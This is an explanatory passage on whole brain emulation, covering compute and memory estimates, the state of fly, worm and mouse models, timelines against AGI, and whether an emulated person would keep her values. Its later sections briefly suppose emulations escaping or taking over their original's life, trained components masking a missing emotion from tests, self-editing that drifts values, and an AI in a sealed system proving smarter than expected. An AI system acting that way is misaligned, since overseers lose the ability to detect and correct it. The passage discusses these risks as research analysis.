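Everything so far concerns how a brain works at a given moment. A brain also changes as it works, and it does so on several timescales:

- Within seconds, a busy synapse may weaken as it runs out of the chemical it releases, then recover. Simple equations describe this well.
- Over minutes and hours, synapses become stronger or weaker in ways that can last. This is probably the basis of learning and memory.
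- Over days and weeks, neurons grow new connections and lose old ones.

The best-known rule for lasting change depends on the timing of spikes. Let $\Delta t$ be the time from an incoming spike to the receiving neuron's own spike. The strength $w$ of the synapse then changes by

$$\Delta w = \begin{cases} A\,e^{-\Delta t/\tau} & \text{if } \Delta t > 0 \\ -B\,e^{\Delta t/\tau} & \text{if } \Delta t < 0 \end{cases}$$

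where $A$ and $B$ are positive constants and $\tau$ is some tens of milliseconds. A synapse that fires just before the receiving neuron, and so may have helped to cause its spike, gets stronger. One that fires just after gets weaker. This simple version fails to predict what happens when neurons fire in bursts or at different rates. More elaborate versions do better, but researchers have tested them mostly in artificial laboratory conditions.

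The main difficulty is observing how synapses change. To learn how a synapse changes over a week, researchers would need detailed images of it at the beginning and the end, but the methods that show enough detail destroy the tissue when the first image is taken. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that has as many neurons as a human brain but leaves out plasticity, because there is too little biological evidence to set the parameters for plasticity across a whole brain.

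The memo suggests growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them in known ways and examining each one at a chosen moment. Each batch of neurons would take one to three months to mature. A million measurements might cost about $100 million, and 100 million measurements $5–10 billion, but according to the memo, nobody knows how many would be needed. Once known, the rules might apply to most people with only small adjustments, in which case the field would have to pay to find them only once.

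A model without lasting plasticity could still do a good deal. Suppose engineers scanned a pharmacist's brain and ran a model of it with every synapse fixed at its scanned strength. If the rest of the model was accurate, she could recognise her husband, remember her training and spot a forged prescription, because all of that was in her brain before the scan. She could probably follow a short conversation. But an hour later she would have no memory of the customer with the forgery, and she would never learn the name of a new drug. According to the memo, such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but not for longer. Engineers could restart it from the original scan for each new question, which might be enough if they only wanted her opinion, but probably not if they wanted her to do a job.

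An emulation with the correct plasticity rules would keep learning as the person would, while an imitator might not. If the rules were slightly wrong, the emulation might start out as the right person and gradually become someone else.

### Running the model

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing power for two reference models. The more detailed one has five-compartment neurons, and synapses that tire and recover but cannot learn. It updates everything 10,000 times a second. That takes about 80,000 operations per second for each of 170 trillion synapses and 3.45 million for each of 86 billion neurons:

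$$(1.7\times10^{14})(8\times10^{4}) + (8.6\times10^{10})(3.45\times10^{6}) \approx 1.4\times10^{19}$$

The synapses account for 98% of the total. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do $6.7\times10^{13}$ ordinary 32-bit operations per second, so by the memo's estimate, emulating a human brain would take about 200,000 of them.

The report makes the requirement look easier to meet because it uses the theoretical peak of a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which is over $10^{20}$ operations per second. By that measure, 14,000 chips would be enough. But the peak figure relies on special circuits for multiplying large, dense tables of numbers. AI models use these circuits constantly, but a brain simulation could make little use of them because the brain's connections are sparse and irregular. The memo's figure is therefore more realistic.

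Most of those operations are unnecessary, however. A typical neuron fires only about once a second, and between spikes a synapse just drifts back towards rest. An event-driven program computes a synapse's state only when a spike arrives, using about 100 operations. This reduces the operations for synapses 800-fold, to $1.7\times10^{16}$ per second. The neurons still need $3\times10^{17}$, so the total falls only about 44-fold, and according to the memo, overheads would probably make the reduction smaller in practice. Zanichelli and colleagues claim a reduction of several orders of magnitude even for this model, which is hard to reconcile with the number of operations each neuron needs.

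After this saving, memory becomes the limit, because even an inactive synapse needs its state stored. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses fill 2.7 petabytes, or 2.7 million gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding this data would take about 34,000 chips. Modelling lasting plasticity might double the amount of data, while storing numbers less precisely or deleting the weakest synapses would reduce it. The memo's central estimate is 20,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to 40,000.

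The lower part of that range depends on deleting synapses, which nobody has validated for detailed brain simulations. Deleting them could be especially risky when copying one person, since some of what distinguishes her from other people may be in her weak synapses. Schons also gives a figure of 20,000 chips, with 1 to 3 petabytes of memory, but this is not independent support because the memo relies on data from the project he led.

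Feng and colleagues save memory in a way that would not work for emulating a real person. Their simulation has 100 trillion synapses and ran on 18,432 nodes of a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They used brain scans to estimate roughly how strongly each region connects to the others, and the program filled in the individual synapses at random. It doesn't have to store them, because it can generate the same random ones again whenever a neuron fires. In a test on part of the brain, regenerating synapses and using a more compact index cut memory use to about a fifth. A real person's synapses are shaped by her life, so no formula can regenerate them. The method also requires synapses that never change, which rules out learning.

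Better hardware will help, but more slowly than processing speeds are improving. Every two years, the processing speed of the best chips has roughly tripled, while the speed at which they read from memory has grown only 1.6-fold and the speed of the links between chips 1.4-fold. Newer chips do have more memory. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes, so about 5,600 of them could hold as much data as 20,000 H100s.

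Renting 20,000 H100s at $2 per chip per hour costs $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million to run them continuously for a year. The memo's full range is $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. These prices are for present-day hardware and don't include the cost of making the emulation.

### How fast an emulation could run

A computer can run a model faster than real time if it finishes each step early. A step represents 0.1 milliseconds, or 100 microseconds, so running at five times human speed leaves 20 microseconds per step. With 20,000 chips, each one handles 4.3 million neurons at about 345 operations per step. If it uses less precise arithmetic, which doubles its speed to about $1.3\times10^{14}$ operations per second, the neurons alone take

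$$\frac{4.3\times10^{6}\times 345}{1.3\times10^{14}} \approx 11\ \text{microseconds}$$

At five times human speed, this leaves 9 microseconds for the synapses and for sending spikes between chips. At ten times, the whole step would have to take 10 microseconds, which is less than the neurons alone need. The memo therefore puts the ceiling at about five times human speed.

This ceiling depends on the budget and the choice of model. Twice as many chips would halve the work for each, and simpler neurons would need far less computation. The time a message takes to travel between chips sets a firmer limit. Feng and colleagues measured about one microsecond for a single hop on their machine, which is as long as an entire step would last at 100 times human speed. This limit is not absolute, because signals also take time to travel along axons. The average delay in Feng's model is about 76 steps,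 so most messages don't have to arrive immediately, but the shortest delay is a single step.

Existing simulations run far slower than this. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 chips, with an average of only 600 synapses per neuron. Schons reports that the simulation ran at 1/120 of real-time speed, mainly because the chips spent so long waiting for messages from each other. The first emulations may therefore have little or no speed advantage over people.

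### A body and surroundings

A brain with no input soon stops working normally, so an emulation would need something to sense and some way to act. Engineers could give it a simulated body in a virtual world. The body's sense organs would turn simulated light and sound into the spikes that real eyes and ears send to the brain, and its muscles would respond to spikes from the emulated brain. Programs that simulate muscles, joints and physical contact already exist, and many were developed for robotics.

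How closely the body must match the original is an open question, and Zanichelli and colleagues give arguments on both sides. A person's skills are adjusted to the length and weight of her limbs, and her hormones and body chemistry constantly affect her mood and drives. But people who lose limbs, receive transplanted organs or hear through electronic implants remain recognisably themselves. A generic body that responds sensibly is therefore probably enough for most skills and memories, provided the emulation can adapt to it. Adapting requires plasticity, so a model with fixed synapses might need a much closer copy of the original body. Body chemistry may be harder to leave out, because an emulation that never got tired or hungry would lack some of the signals that influenced the person's decisions every day.

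### Checking the copy against the person

Small errors in a brain model can build up over time, much as they do in a driving model trained to imitate people. Sandberg and Bostrom's standard is that these errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise. To apply it, researchers have to measure how much a person's behavior varies when the same situation comes up twice, as Park and colleagues did with surveys.

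Researchers can check a model by comparing its activity with recordings. In a test called ZAPBench, a model is given 10 seconds of activity from over 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish and has to predict the next 30 seconds. Researchers can also compare behaviour by putting a virtual animal in new surroundings and seeing whether it acts like a real one. Or they can interfere with particular neurons in both the animal and the model and see whether the effects match. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend combining such tests, since a model could do well on any one of them for the wrong reasons.

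Most of the data for comparing a human emulation with the original person would have to come from before the scan, and no recording would cover more than a tiny fraction of her neurons. Friends could talk to the emulation and judge whether it was her. That might reveal large errors within a day, but a slight error in how the emulation learns could take months to show. By then the emulation would have had experiences that the original person never had, and nobody could ask her how they would have changed her.

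## How far brain emulation has got

Nobody has yet built an emulation, even of a worm, that is good enough for that kind of check. A faithful model needs both a wiring map and recordings of the neurons at work, and researchers don't yet have nearly complete versions of both for any animal. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons estimates how much of each nervous system researchers have recorded at once. The mapping figures come mostly from Zanichelli and colleagues.

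| | Neurons | Share recorded at once | Wiring mapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | About 50% | All |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | About 80% | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished |
| Fruit fly | About 160,000, with nerve cord | About 1% | All |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1–2% | About 0.2% |
| Human | About 86 billion | Almost none | Less than a millionth |

### The missing worm

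In 1986, after 15 years of work, biologists published a map of the neural wiring of *C. elegans*, a worm one millimetre long. They used images of several worms, so the map doesn't match any one animal exactly. Critics of emulation often ask how anyone could copy a human brain when researchers have had this map for four decades and still haven't produced a convincing digital worm.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, simulated the worm's neurons, muscles and body. Its worm could crawl, but signals went only from the neurons to the body, so it couldn't respond to its surroundings. BAAIWorm, which Chinese researchers introduced in 2024, added signals from the body back to the neurons. It models 136 of the 302 neurons in fine detail, along with 96 muscles. The builders checked five of the model neurons against electrical recordings, then adjusted the connections until activity across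 the network resembled that of real worms. The simulated worm crawls towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag. Its connections are fixed, so it can't learn, although a real worm learns which smells go with food.

The wiring map leaves out a lot, even in so small an animal. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that stimulated worm neurons one by one and measured the effects on others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often didn't travel as the map predicted, partly because neurons release chemicals that reach cells they aren't connected to. Recordings could fill some of these gaps, but a crawling worm twists so much that researchers have followed less than a third of its neurons at a time. Schons therefore blames the delay in emulating the worm on a lack of data. That explanation is fair, but it also confirms that a complete wiring map was not enough.

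### A fly that feeds but cannot walk

In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a working model from it using the simplest kind of spiking neuron. Every synapse in the model has the same strength, so ten synapses between two neurons have ten times the effect of one. Whether a neuron excites or inhibits others depends on the chemical it is thought to release. Shiu's team fitted only one number, the strength of a synapse, to match a feeding neuron's known response to sugar.

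They then stimulated the model's taste and touch neurons to see which other neurons responded. They compared the results with experiments on real flies, including some in which researchers switched particular neurons on or off. The model got 91% of 164 predictions right. This is strong evidence that wiring carries a lot of information about what a brain does. But the predictions were mainly about feeding and grooming. The model's neurons are also inactive until something stimulates them, whereas a real brain is always active.

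In March 2026, Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and eating. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for the fly, the same figure as Shiu's score for a model without a body. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026), reports no separate measurement of behaviour.

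According to that account, the demonstration connected Shiu's brain model to an existing simulated body. Sugar or dust in the virtual world activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and the program then reads a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. It translates their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom", and ready-made controllers move the joints. The walking controller had been trained to imitate real flies, so the best-known demonstration of brain emulation so far relied on imitation learning to walk.

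Eon Systems says its simulated fly has no plasticity or learning, and almost nothing corresponding to hormones, hunger or arousal. It also lacks the ventral nerve cord, a real fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, where about 15,000 neurons turn commands into leg movements. Activity in the visual system, which was prominent in the video, had little effect on what the simulated fly did.

Outside critics objected mainly to the word "uploaded". *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script (if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise walk) could replace the brain model without changing the video much. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body with built-in balance can turn even random signals into steps, which hides the brain model's errors. The foundation wants researchers to compare the model's internal activity with a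 living fly's, during a task and at rest. Some of the company's advisers were unhappy too. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Kenneth Hayworth, who had advised against claiming an upload without very good evidence. Robin Hanson, another adviser, reposted his comment.

Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington showed that a walking body is weak evidence of an accurate brain emulation. They connected a simulated worm nervous system to a fly's body and used reinforcement learning to train a network that translated the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu agreed that Eon's fly was not a full copy and suggested calling it an "embodied model".

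Two maps published in 2026 add the missing nerve cord. One, from a female fly, appeared in June. The other, by Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, covers a male fly's brain and nerve cord. It has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, making it the largest brain map to date by number of neurons, according to Januszewski and Jain (2026) in *A connectomics milestone*.

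Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, ran both maps in simulated bodies, again with simple neurons and no learning. Some behaviour came directly from the wiring. Sugar on the mouthparts made the fly extend its proboscis in every run, and when something pushed a leg joint, the leg pushed back. With the male map, an approaching dark disc set off a take-off signal. But neither model could hold its body off the ground or coordinate six legs, and in free flight the fly tipped over within a quarter of a second. Real flies also readily extend the proboscis when they stand on sugar, but neither model did. The relevant neurons were all in the maps, so counting synapses is probably too crude a way to estimate how strongly neurons affect each other.

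The feeding response kept working when Muñoz Arias shuffled connections among neurons of the same type, so the wiring of a typical fly is apparently enough to produce it. What an individual fly has learned presumably depends on finer differences, and none of these models tests whether a map captures them.

Muñoz Arias also rebuilt another team's virtual fly, which had seemed to find food by smell only when it had the real wiring. The rebuilt fly reached 22.8 of 32 food sources on average. A hand-written rule slowed the legs on the side where the smell was stronger, and without that rule the fly reached only 1.9, no better than wandering at random. The brain model contributed only one number, which set the strength and direction of the rule's effect. When the experimenter set that number to a fixed value, a fly with scrambled wiring did as well as one with the real wiring.

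### Fish and mice

Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so a microscope can image most of the brain at once. For ZAPBench, researchers recorded one larva's brain activity for about two hours while it reacted to moving patterns and flashes of light. They then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. Januszewski and Jain report that Google has released a preliminary dataset combining activity and structure from a single larva. Modellers need both from the same brain to learn how one predicts the other.

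The ZAPBench recordings have about one frame per second, roughly a hundred times too slow for the fastest neurons. One model trained on them predicted the next moment much better than longer stretches, and training it first on two other fish did not help. The lack of improvement is weak evidence that data from many individuals may be hard to combine into an emulation, though Zanichelli and colleagues caution against reading much into one attempt. A more encouraging study mapped about 3,000 neurons in one fish's brainstem, and a simple model based on that map correctly predicted how groups of neurons in 20 other fish respond to eye position.

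The best behavioural model of the fish, simZFish, covers only one reflex, which makes the fish swim to stay in place when its surroundings seem to move. Each unit in the model's network represents a group of neurons. Its builders put the network in a swimming robot, which held its position in flowing water by sight alone.

In mice, researchers have recorded up to a million neurons at once, at two frames per second, across the upper surface of the brain. The largest detailed map covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex and contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. A 2020 model of the visual cortex had about 52,000 neurons, and researchers tuned the connections until the neurons' firing matched recordings from live mice. No rodent brain model has yet controlled a simulated body, so researchers can't yet compare a model's behaviour with a real mouse's.

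### Large simulations of the human brain

The best-known attempts to simulate a mammal's brain ran into this shortage of data. The Blue Brain Project began in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain. The European Union's Human Brain Project took up related goals in 2013, with a budget of about €1 billion over a decade. Blue Brain published models of parts of a rat's brain, one with 4.2 million neurons, well under a tenth of the total. Schons credits the work with useful tools and data but says that several of the original goals proved harder than expected. Both projects started before anyone had mapped even a fly's brain. Their modellers had to fill in most connections by assumption, and more computing power could not make up for the missing measurements.

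Human simulations still depend on assumptions of this kind. The largest detailed map of human brain tissue covers about one cubic millimetre, and by the time of the 2025 report, people had fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. The Fudan simulation of 86 billion simple neurons took its wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, which was far too coarse to show individual cells. According to Schons, the simulation covered about five minutes of brain time, which must have taken about ten hours to run. It showed that a supercomputer can handle that many neurons, but it can't have copied the researcher's memories or opinions, because the scan didn't contain them. The newer Shenzhen simulation has the same limitation, because it fills in its synapses at random.

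A digital brain project at Stanford, which The Transmitter covered in November 2026, trains a model on recorded brain activity and does not copy one person's wiring. Such a model might predict brain activity well, but using it to copy a particular person would be closer to imitation learning than to emulation.

### When emulations might arrive

Schons thinks an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval fish could arrive within three to eight years, given enough money. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and an emulation of a generic human by the late 2040s. He says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which would put a human emulation as late as the 2090s.

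Other researchers are more cautious. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports that many fly neuroscientists thought uploading a fly was probably decades away. The disagreement is partly about what counts as an upload, since an uploaded fly would have to do everything the original could, including remember what it had learned. MIT's McGovern Institute cites estimates that mapping the mouse brain's wiring will alone take another 10 to 15 years. If so, a mouse emulation in the 2030s would have to follow almost as soon as the map was finished.

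AI has advanced much faster than brain emulation. By December 2026, no brain emulation could yet walk like a fly, but AI systems often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They had also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

In 1994 Hanson expected emulation to arrive before AGI because intelligence was hard to write by hand. Developers have since avoided that difficulty by training systems on data. In the 2026 forum memo on emulation and AI safety, Schons expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. He reports that almost everyone who has considered the question expects AGI to arrive before a human emulation. He took up the subject hoping that emulation would reduce the dangers of AI, but the speed of AI development has made him less sure that it will. The order is not certain, and someone who expected AGI only around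 2050 would have to take Schons's central date for a human emulation seriously.

Better AI could speed up emulation, particularly by taking over proofreading. But Schons doubts it would speed up the whole process nearly as much as the proofreading, because most of the remaining work is physical. Brain tissue has to soak, swell and sit under microscopes, and many of the skills take years of laboratory practice to learn.

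The memo estimates how long the work would take if AGI arrived tomorrow and superintelligent AI then removed every delay that wasn't physical. Three stages would remain, mostly one after another:

1. *Learning how neurons change.* Experimenters have to wait for neurons grown in dishes to mature, which adds at least several months even with unlimited resources.
2. *Testing the method on mice.* The builders would want to scan and emulate at least one whole mouse brain, and probably several. Even an optimistic cycle of building, testing and correcting takes about two months.
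3. *Scanning the person.* Preparing the tissue takes several weeks, however much equipment is available. Finishing the scan within a year would take about 16,000 fast microscopes, and finishing within three months would take four times as many.

The builders couldn't safely skip the work on mice, because they would have only one chance to scan the person and might learn too late that they should have labeled one more protein. The memo gives an estimate of about six months if every stage works the first time and money is no obstacle, but describes more than a year as more realistic.

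This estimate is rough and could be too high or too low. Molecular simulations might replace some of the experiments in dishes, which would save months. But the estimate assumes AI well beyond AGI, and systems that only matched human researchers would probably take longer. Faults in how an emulation learns could also take a long time to find, since researchers can't observe a year of learning in a living mouse in less than a year. A careful team might then want to repeat the whole test on monkeys before scanning a person.

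## Whether an emulation would keep the person's values

The argument that an emulation would keep a person's values is that they are somewhere in her brain, so a good enough copy of the brain would have them too. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018), a paper on whom to scan first, assumes that the emulation is indistinguishable from the original brain and therefore inherits the person's traits. That is reasonable for a perfect copy at the moment it starts running. But a real emulation would have flaws, its interests might conflict with the original person's, and it would go on to live a life that no human has lived. Even if it kept her values, it would have the values of only one person.

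### Slightly wrong but recognisable

Small chemical changes in the brain can alter how people feel and decide without making them incoherent. Common antidepressants change people's emotional responses, and sedatives such as diazepam interfere with forming new memories. Lost sleep makes most people more irritable and worse at judging risks. One common genetic variant changes a single amino acid in an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, and researchers have linked it to differences in how people think, though the effects seem to be small. By contrast, some patients who lose large pieces of brain tissue can still talk and reason. An emulation with accurate wiring and slightly wrong chemistry might therefore speak fluently and remember the person's wedding, but have the judgement of someone who has spent months on the wrong medication.

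Errors in plasticity would take longer to show. Suppose the emulated pharmacist learns a little less than she should from unpleasant experiences. On the first morning she refuses a forged prescription, because the scan preserved that habit. Over the following months she makes the usual small mistakes, but they bother her less than they would have bothered the original, and she gradually becomes careless about doses. Her colleagues might never find her behavior strange on any single day.

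How far an emulation drifts from the person's values depends on the kind of error. In the discussion of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay by the AI researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one commenter suggested that random noise in each neuron's spikes might average out, while subtly wrong memories could do much more damage. Benson-Tilsen expected worse errors, in which whole aspects of neural activity would be missing or distorted. The emulation might then fail to form new concepts, or feel no dread about things it ought to dread. As a rough illustration, suppose that faulty learning shifts some trait, such as caution, by one unit a day. After a year, the typical shift is $\sqrt{365}$, or about 19 units, if the direction is random each day, and 365 units if the direction is always the same.

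Hanson is more optimistic about getting the details right. He argues in *The Age of Em* that evolution made the brain's signal processing robust, so the parts of a cell that carry signals should be largely isolated from the rest of its chemistry. Artificial ears and eyes already work without copying most of the biology they replace. Sandberg and Bostrom call a related condition *scale separation*, meaning that a system's large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on its smallest details. For example, a program can emulate an old computer's logic without modelling the currents in its chips. Nobody knows whether the brain has scale separation at a level convenient for emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced decisions, so small disturbances can sometimes have large effects.

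Steven Byrnes quotes Hanson's argument in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023) and replies with cases where what the brain does depends heavily on slow chemistry. An animal learns to avoid a new food if it feels sick a few hours after trying it, but not if the sickness comes within minutes or days later. The new taste starts two molecular processes in certain neurons after 15 to 30 minutes. One ends about three hours after the taste, and the other after about eight. Researchers who tested these neurons for a few seconds at a time would miss the effect. Hanson's argument seems strongest for seeing, hearing and speaking, which rely on fast spikes, and weaker for moods and motives, where slow chemistry matters more.

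### The parts of the brain that care

Byrnes uses the term *steering system* for the largely inborn circuits, mostly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, that supply drives and rewards such as hunger, pain and the pleasure of company. In his view, most of the cortex is for learning. The pharmacist's cortex stores what she knows about her patients, and her steering system is part of the reason she cares when one of them comes to harm.

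The cortex is probably easier to copy than the steering system. It is fairly uniform, so researchers who understand one patch already understand much of the rest. In the discussion of Benson-Tilsen's essay, Byrnes describes the steering system as a tangle of a few thousand groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as tracking loneliness. He estimates that scientists carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year. At that rate, 2,000 groups would take two centuries, so he wants wiring maps that would show researchers where to look first. A copied cortex is also easier to test, because checking whether an emulation has solved an equation is much easier than checking whether it gets angry at the right times.

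One of Byrnes's examples shows how little a wiring map may reveal about these circuits. While a mother nurses her young, oxytocin neurons in her hypothalamus fire together in a burst every few minutes, releasing the hormone that makes her milk flow. These neurons have no synapses or electrical junctions with each other, so for a long time nobody could explain how they synchronized. Researchers took about twenty years to build a model that reproduced the bursts. In that model, the cells release chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals, and the chemicals spread through the surrounding tissue.

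Existing standards for emulation don't require a model to include much of the steering system. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the animal's neurons. In humans, the cortex and cerebellum contain about 99% of neurons, so a model could leave out the hypothalamus and brainstem and still qualify. The threshold may be useful for measuring engineering progress, but meeting it is almost no evidence that an emulation would keep the person's values.

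An emulation with a good cortex and a poor steering system might behave well at first, because much of the pharmacist's conduct is habit she learned long ago. It would also pass the prediction test, since it would still know why an overdose is bad. But if harm to a patient no longer distressed it, nothing would reinforce those habits, and new experience could slowly replace them.

### Filling the gaps with machine learning

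The builders of an emulation will not be able to measure everything in the brain, so they will probably train models to supply what is missing. Benson-Tilsen points to two fly models from 2024 in which modellers already set the unknown parameters by training, in one case to match some of the fly's behaviour and in the other to do well at a task. He argues that every gap filled this way weakens the reason for trusting an emulation, because it is much easier to find a component that works than one that works as the human component does. It is also easier to reward a model for useful behaviour than for resembling a human.

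Benson-Tilsen imagines an emulation that is just like the person for 30 seconds and then slowly diverges, because it learns through trained substitutes for the brain's own learning rules. At first, almost everything the emulated pharmacist does comes from the synapses in her scan. Ten minutes later, she is using information that the substitute rules have stored. By the next day, she relies on them for all her memories since waking, and after some weeks they have also altered many of the scanned synapses. Benson-Tilsen expects the emulation to become gradually more alien, and the substitutes could also make it very capable.

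A trained component in such an emulation is in effect an imitator. It may match the real component on all the available data and still behave differently in new conditions, just as a system that imitates the honest-looking shop assistant may learn the wrong motive. The danger depends on how the builders train the emulation. If they fit the component to recordings of single human neurons over several days, they can measure its errors directly, and the structure around it is still human. If they instead train the whole emulation until it talks sensibly, other parts may learn to act as though a missing emotion were there, which would make its absence hard to detect.

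A commenter on Byrnes's post proposed a method that relies almost entirely on training. Researchers would record a mouse with cameras and sensors, train a neural network to control a digital mouse in the same way, and then train a second network to predict the first one's settings from brain scans. The commenter said that neuroscience would help but is not strictly necessary. The result would be closer to an imitator that uses a scan than to an emulation, and the fact that the scan came from a mouse would not be enough to show that the imitator had that mouse's motives.

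### Whether the emulation would serve the original

Even an excellent copy is a separate agent, and Cole Wyeth asks in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* how far it would act for the person it came from. He makes claims of two kinds. "Upload sufficiency" means that emulating someone is enough to get an agent aligned with her, and "upload necessity" means that nothing else will do. Each has a weak and a strong version:

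| | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | A typical emulation cares at least a little about its original. | An emulation can be almost perfectly aligned with its original, and can even serve only what she wanted before the scan. |
| Necessity | It is very hard in practice to build a smarter agent aligned with someone unless it is built around an emulation of her. | It is impossible to build a perfectly aligned successor that is not an emulation. |

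Wyeth is confident of weak sufficiency. If an emulation of a randomly chosen, psychologically normal person came to control everything, he expects it would want its original to survive and would protect her. He thinks strong sufficiency is roughly true of some people but not all. An emulation forced to work constantly for nothing might try to escape and take over its original's life, and torture could turn almost any emulation against its original. Without precautions, the two would also become less alike over time, and the emulation would have to keep studying the original to know what she now wanted.

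The two could conflict even without mistreatment or drift, because some values refer to the person who has them. Wyeth wants to solve mathematical problems himself for the next ten thousand years, not just to have them solved. The pharmacist may want her patients to be safe, but she may also want to look after them herself and grow old with her husband. While there is only one of her, these wishes rarely conflict. If an emulation runs alongside her, both want the patients to be safe and can work together on that, but each also wants the job and the husband for herself, even if the copy is perfect.

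Known scanning methods would destroy the original brain, so this rivalry wouldn't arise until someone copied the emulation. Even then, the person might not get what she wanted for herself. Sandberg and Bostrom's most demanding standard for an emulation is that the original could rationally care about it as she cares about her own future. *Replication Ethics* (2017) points out that even a conscious emulation might not be the same person in the way that someone is the same person a second later. Wyeth thinks values can often be "re-centred" on the emulation, so that the original counts its successes as her own, but he expects this to fail for people whose values are tied very closely to being one particular person in one particular place.

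He argues for necessity on the grounds that a program that kept learning someone's goals would eventually become nearly an emulation of her, lacking only irrelevant details such as how she bends her wrist when she flosses. He finds even strong necessity plausible for nearly everyone.

Altruists, parents and friends are obvious counterexamples, since they care about people they are not copies of. Wyeth replies that most altruists still care more about themselves, and that parents and children agree partly because parents shape their children's values. He thinks friends are close to the extent that they can simulate each other's minds, so he counts friendship as evidence for his view. His reply about friendship makes the claim hard to test, because any agent that serves someone well must know a lot about her, and Wyeth can count that knowledge as a partial emulation. He does accept one counterexample,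 an agent slightly smarter than its user and confined to a sealed computer system, which might be made to serve her without being aligned with her. But he doubts that it matters much in practice, because he finds it hard to imagine how anyone could verify that the agent was no smarter than expected.

One commenter argued against the necessity claim, suggesting that some other kind of AI could serve a person better than an emulation. The commenter's reason was that people's wishes are often vague and inconsistent, and if there is a right way to clarify and reconcile them, an emulation might lack the ability or inclination to find it. Wyeth answered that some emulations would probably find it, and that the others would have plenty of time once the immediate danger from AI had passed.

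### What a new life could do to a perfect copy

Wyeth gives the example of ruining a good emulation by running it 10,000 times faster than everything around it until it goes insane. At that speed, the emulation would experience about 27 years for each day outside, and would wait about a week for a friend who takes a minute to answer. The first emulations would probably run at no more than a few times human speed. But even at five times human speed, an emulation would live through a century in 20 years without aging.

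Ordinary experience changes people too. One commenter told Wyeth that his own values had changed in ten years and that a faster copy would quickly diverge. Wyeth replied that people usually endorse such changes, and that he still feels protective towards his younger self. The commenter called this mostly a tautology, because people judge their present values by those same values. He could imagine becoming, after hundreds of years, someone he would now find horrifying. Both agreed that values become more stable in adulthood. That is some reassurance about the first few decades, but nobody has lived long enough to show whether the stability would last for centuries.

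Benson-Tilsen worries about an emulation that is very powerful, cut off from the rest of humanity, and able to edit its own mind. Suppose the emulated pharmacist removes her tiredness, then the anxiety that keeps interrupting her work. That anxiety also used to make her phone the doctor about an odd dose. Only the person produced by the earlier edits would need to approve each new one. Benson-Tilsen still thinks an emulation could probably improve itself well with safeguards, and that the risk might be worth taking because he considers the danger from AI so great.

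Roger Dearnaley, in *3. Uploading*, part of a series on AI and ethics, argues that superhuman abilities would corrupt even some very moral people. His evidence is the record of autocrats, who may not be typical. He also doubts that virtual luxuries would keep an emulated dictator content, since dictators also want security, admiration and obedience, and rarely retire, having made too many enemies. The record doesn't show whether power changes people or only reveals what they were already like. A more accurate copy wouldn't help in either case, because power would change the copy too or reveal bad values that were in the brain before the scan.

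### One person's values

Dearnaley warns against the false and dangerous assumption that someone with human values must be aligned with other humans. Joseph Stalin had human values but was not aligned with the people he ruled. In Dearnaley's view, a truly well-aligned agent would have no selfish desires, a higher standard than people expect even of saints. He grants that most people have a conscience and a sense of fairness, so they would usually be less dangerous than an AI with some arbitrary goal.

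Screening out psychopaths would not solve the problem. A commenter on Wyeth's post described a charming and almost completely amoral chief executive, but also gave the example of some of the commenter's own distant ancestors. These ancestors already had freedom of worship, and they left because they wanted communities where the government would punish dissent. They sincerely believed that punishing dissent was good, and a faithful emulation of one of them would believe it too.

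Wyeth's answer is to emulate many people, more than ten once the technology is well tested and eventually perhaps everyone, so that the decent ones can band together and restrain the rest. Societies already cope with dangerous people this way, and it is a good answer as long as no emulation is much more powerful than the others. Someone would still have to choose the first group. Wyeth suggested people who are good at philosophy, but another commenter objected that such a group would contain far too many atheists to represent humanity. The choice could matter for a very long time. Human institutions change partly because the people who run them are eventually replaced, but 80,000 Hours warns that digital people could lock in their values because they would not age or die.

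### Checking an emulation's values

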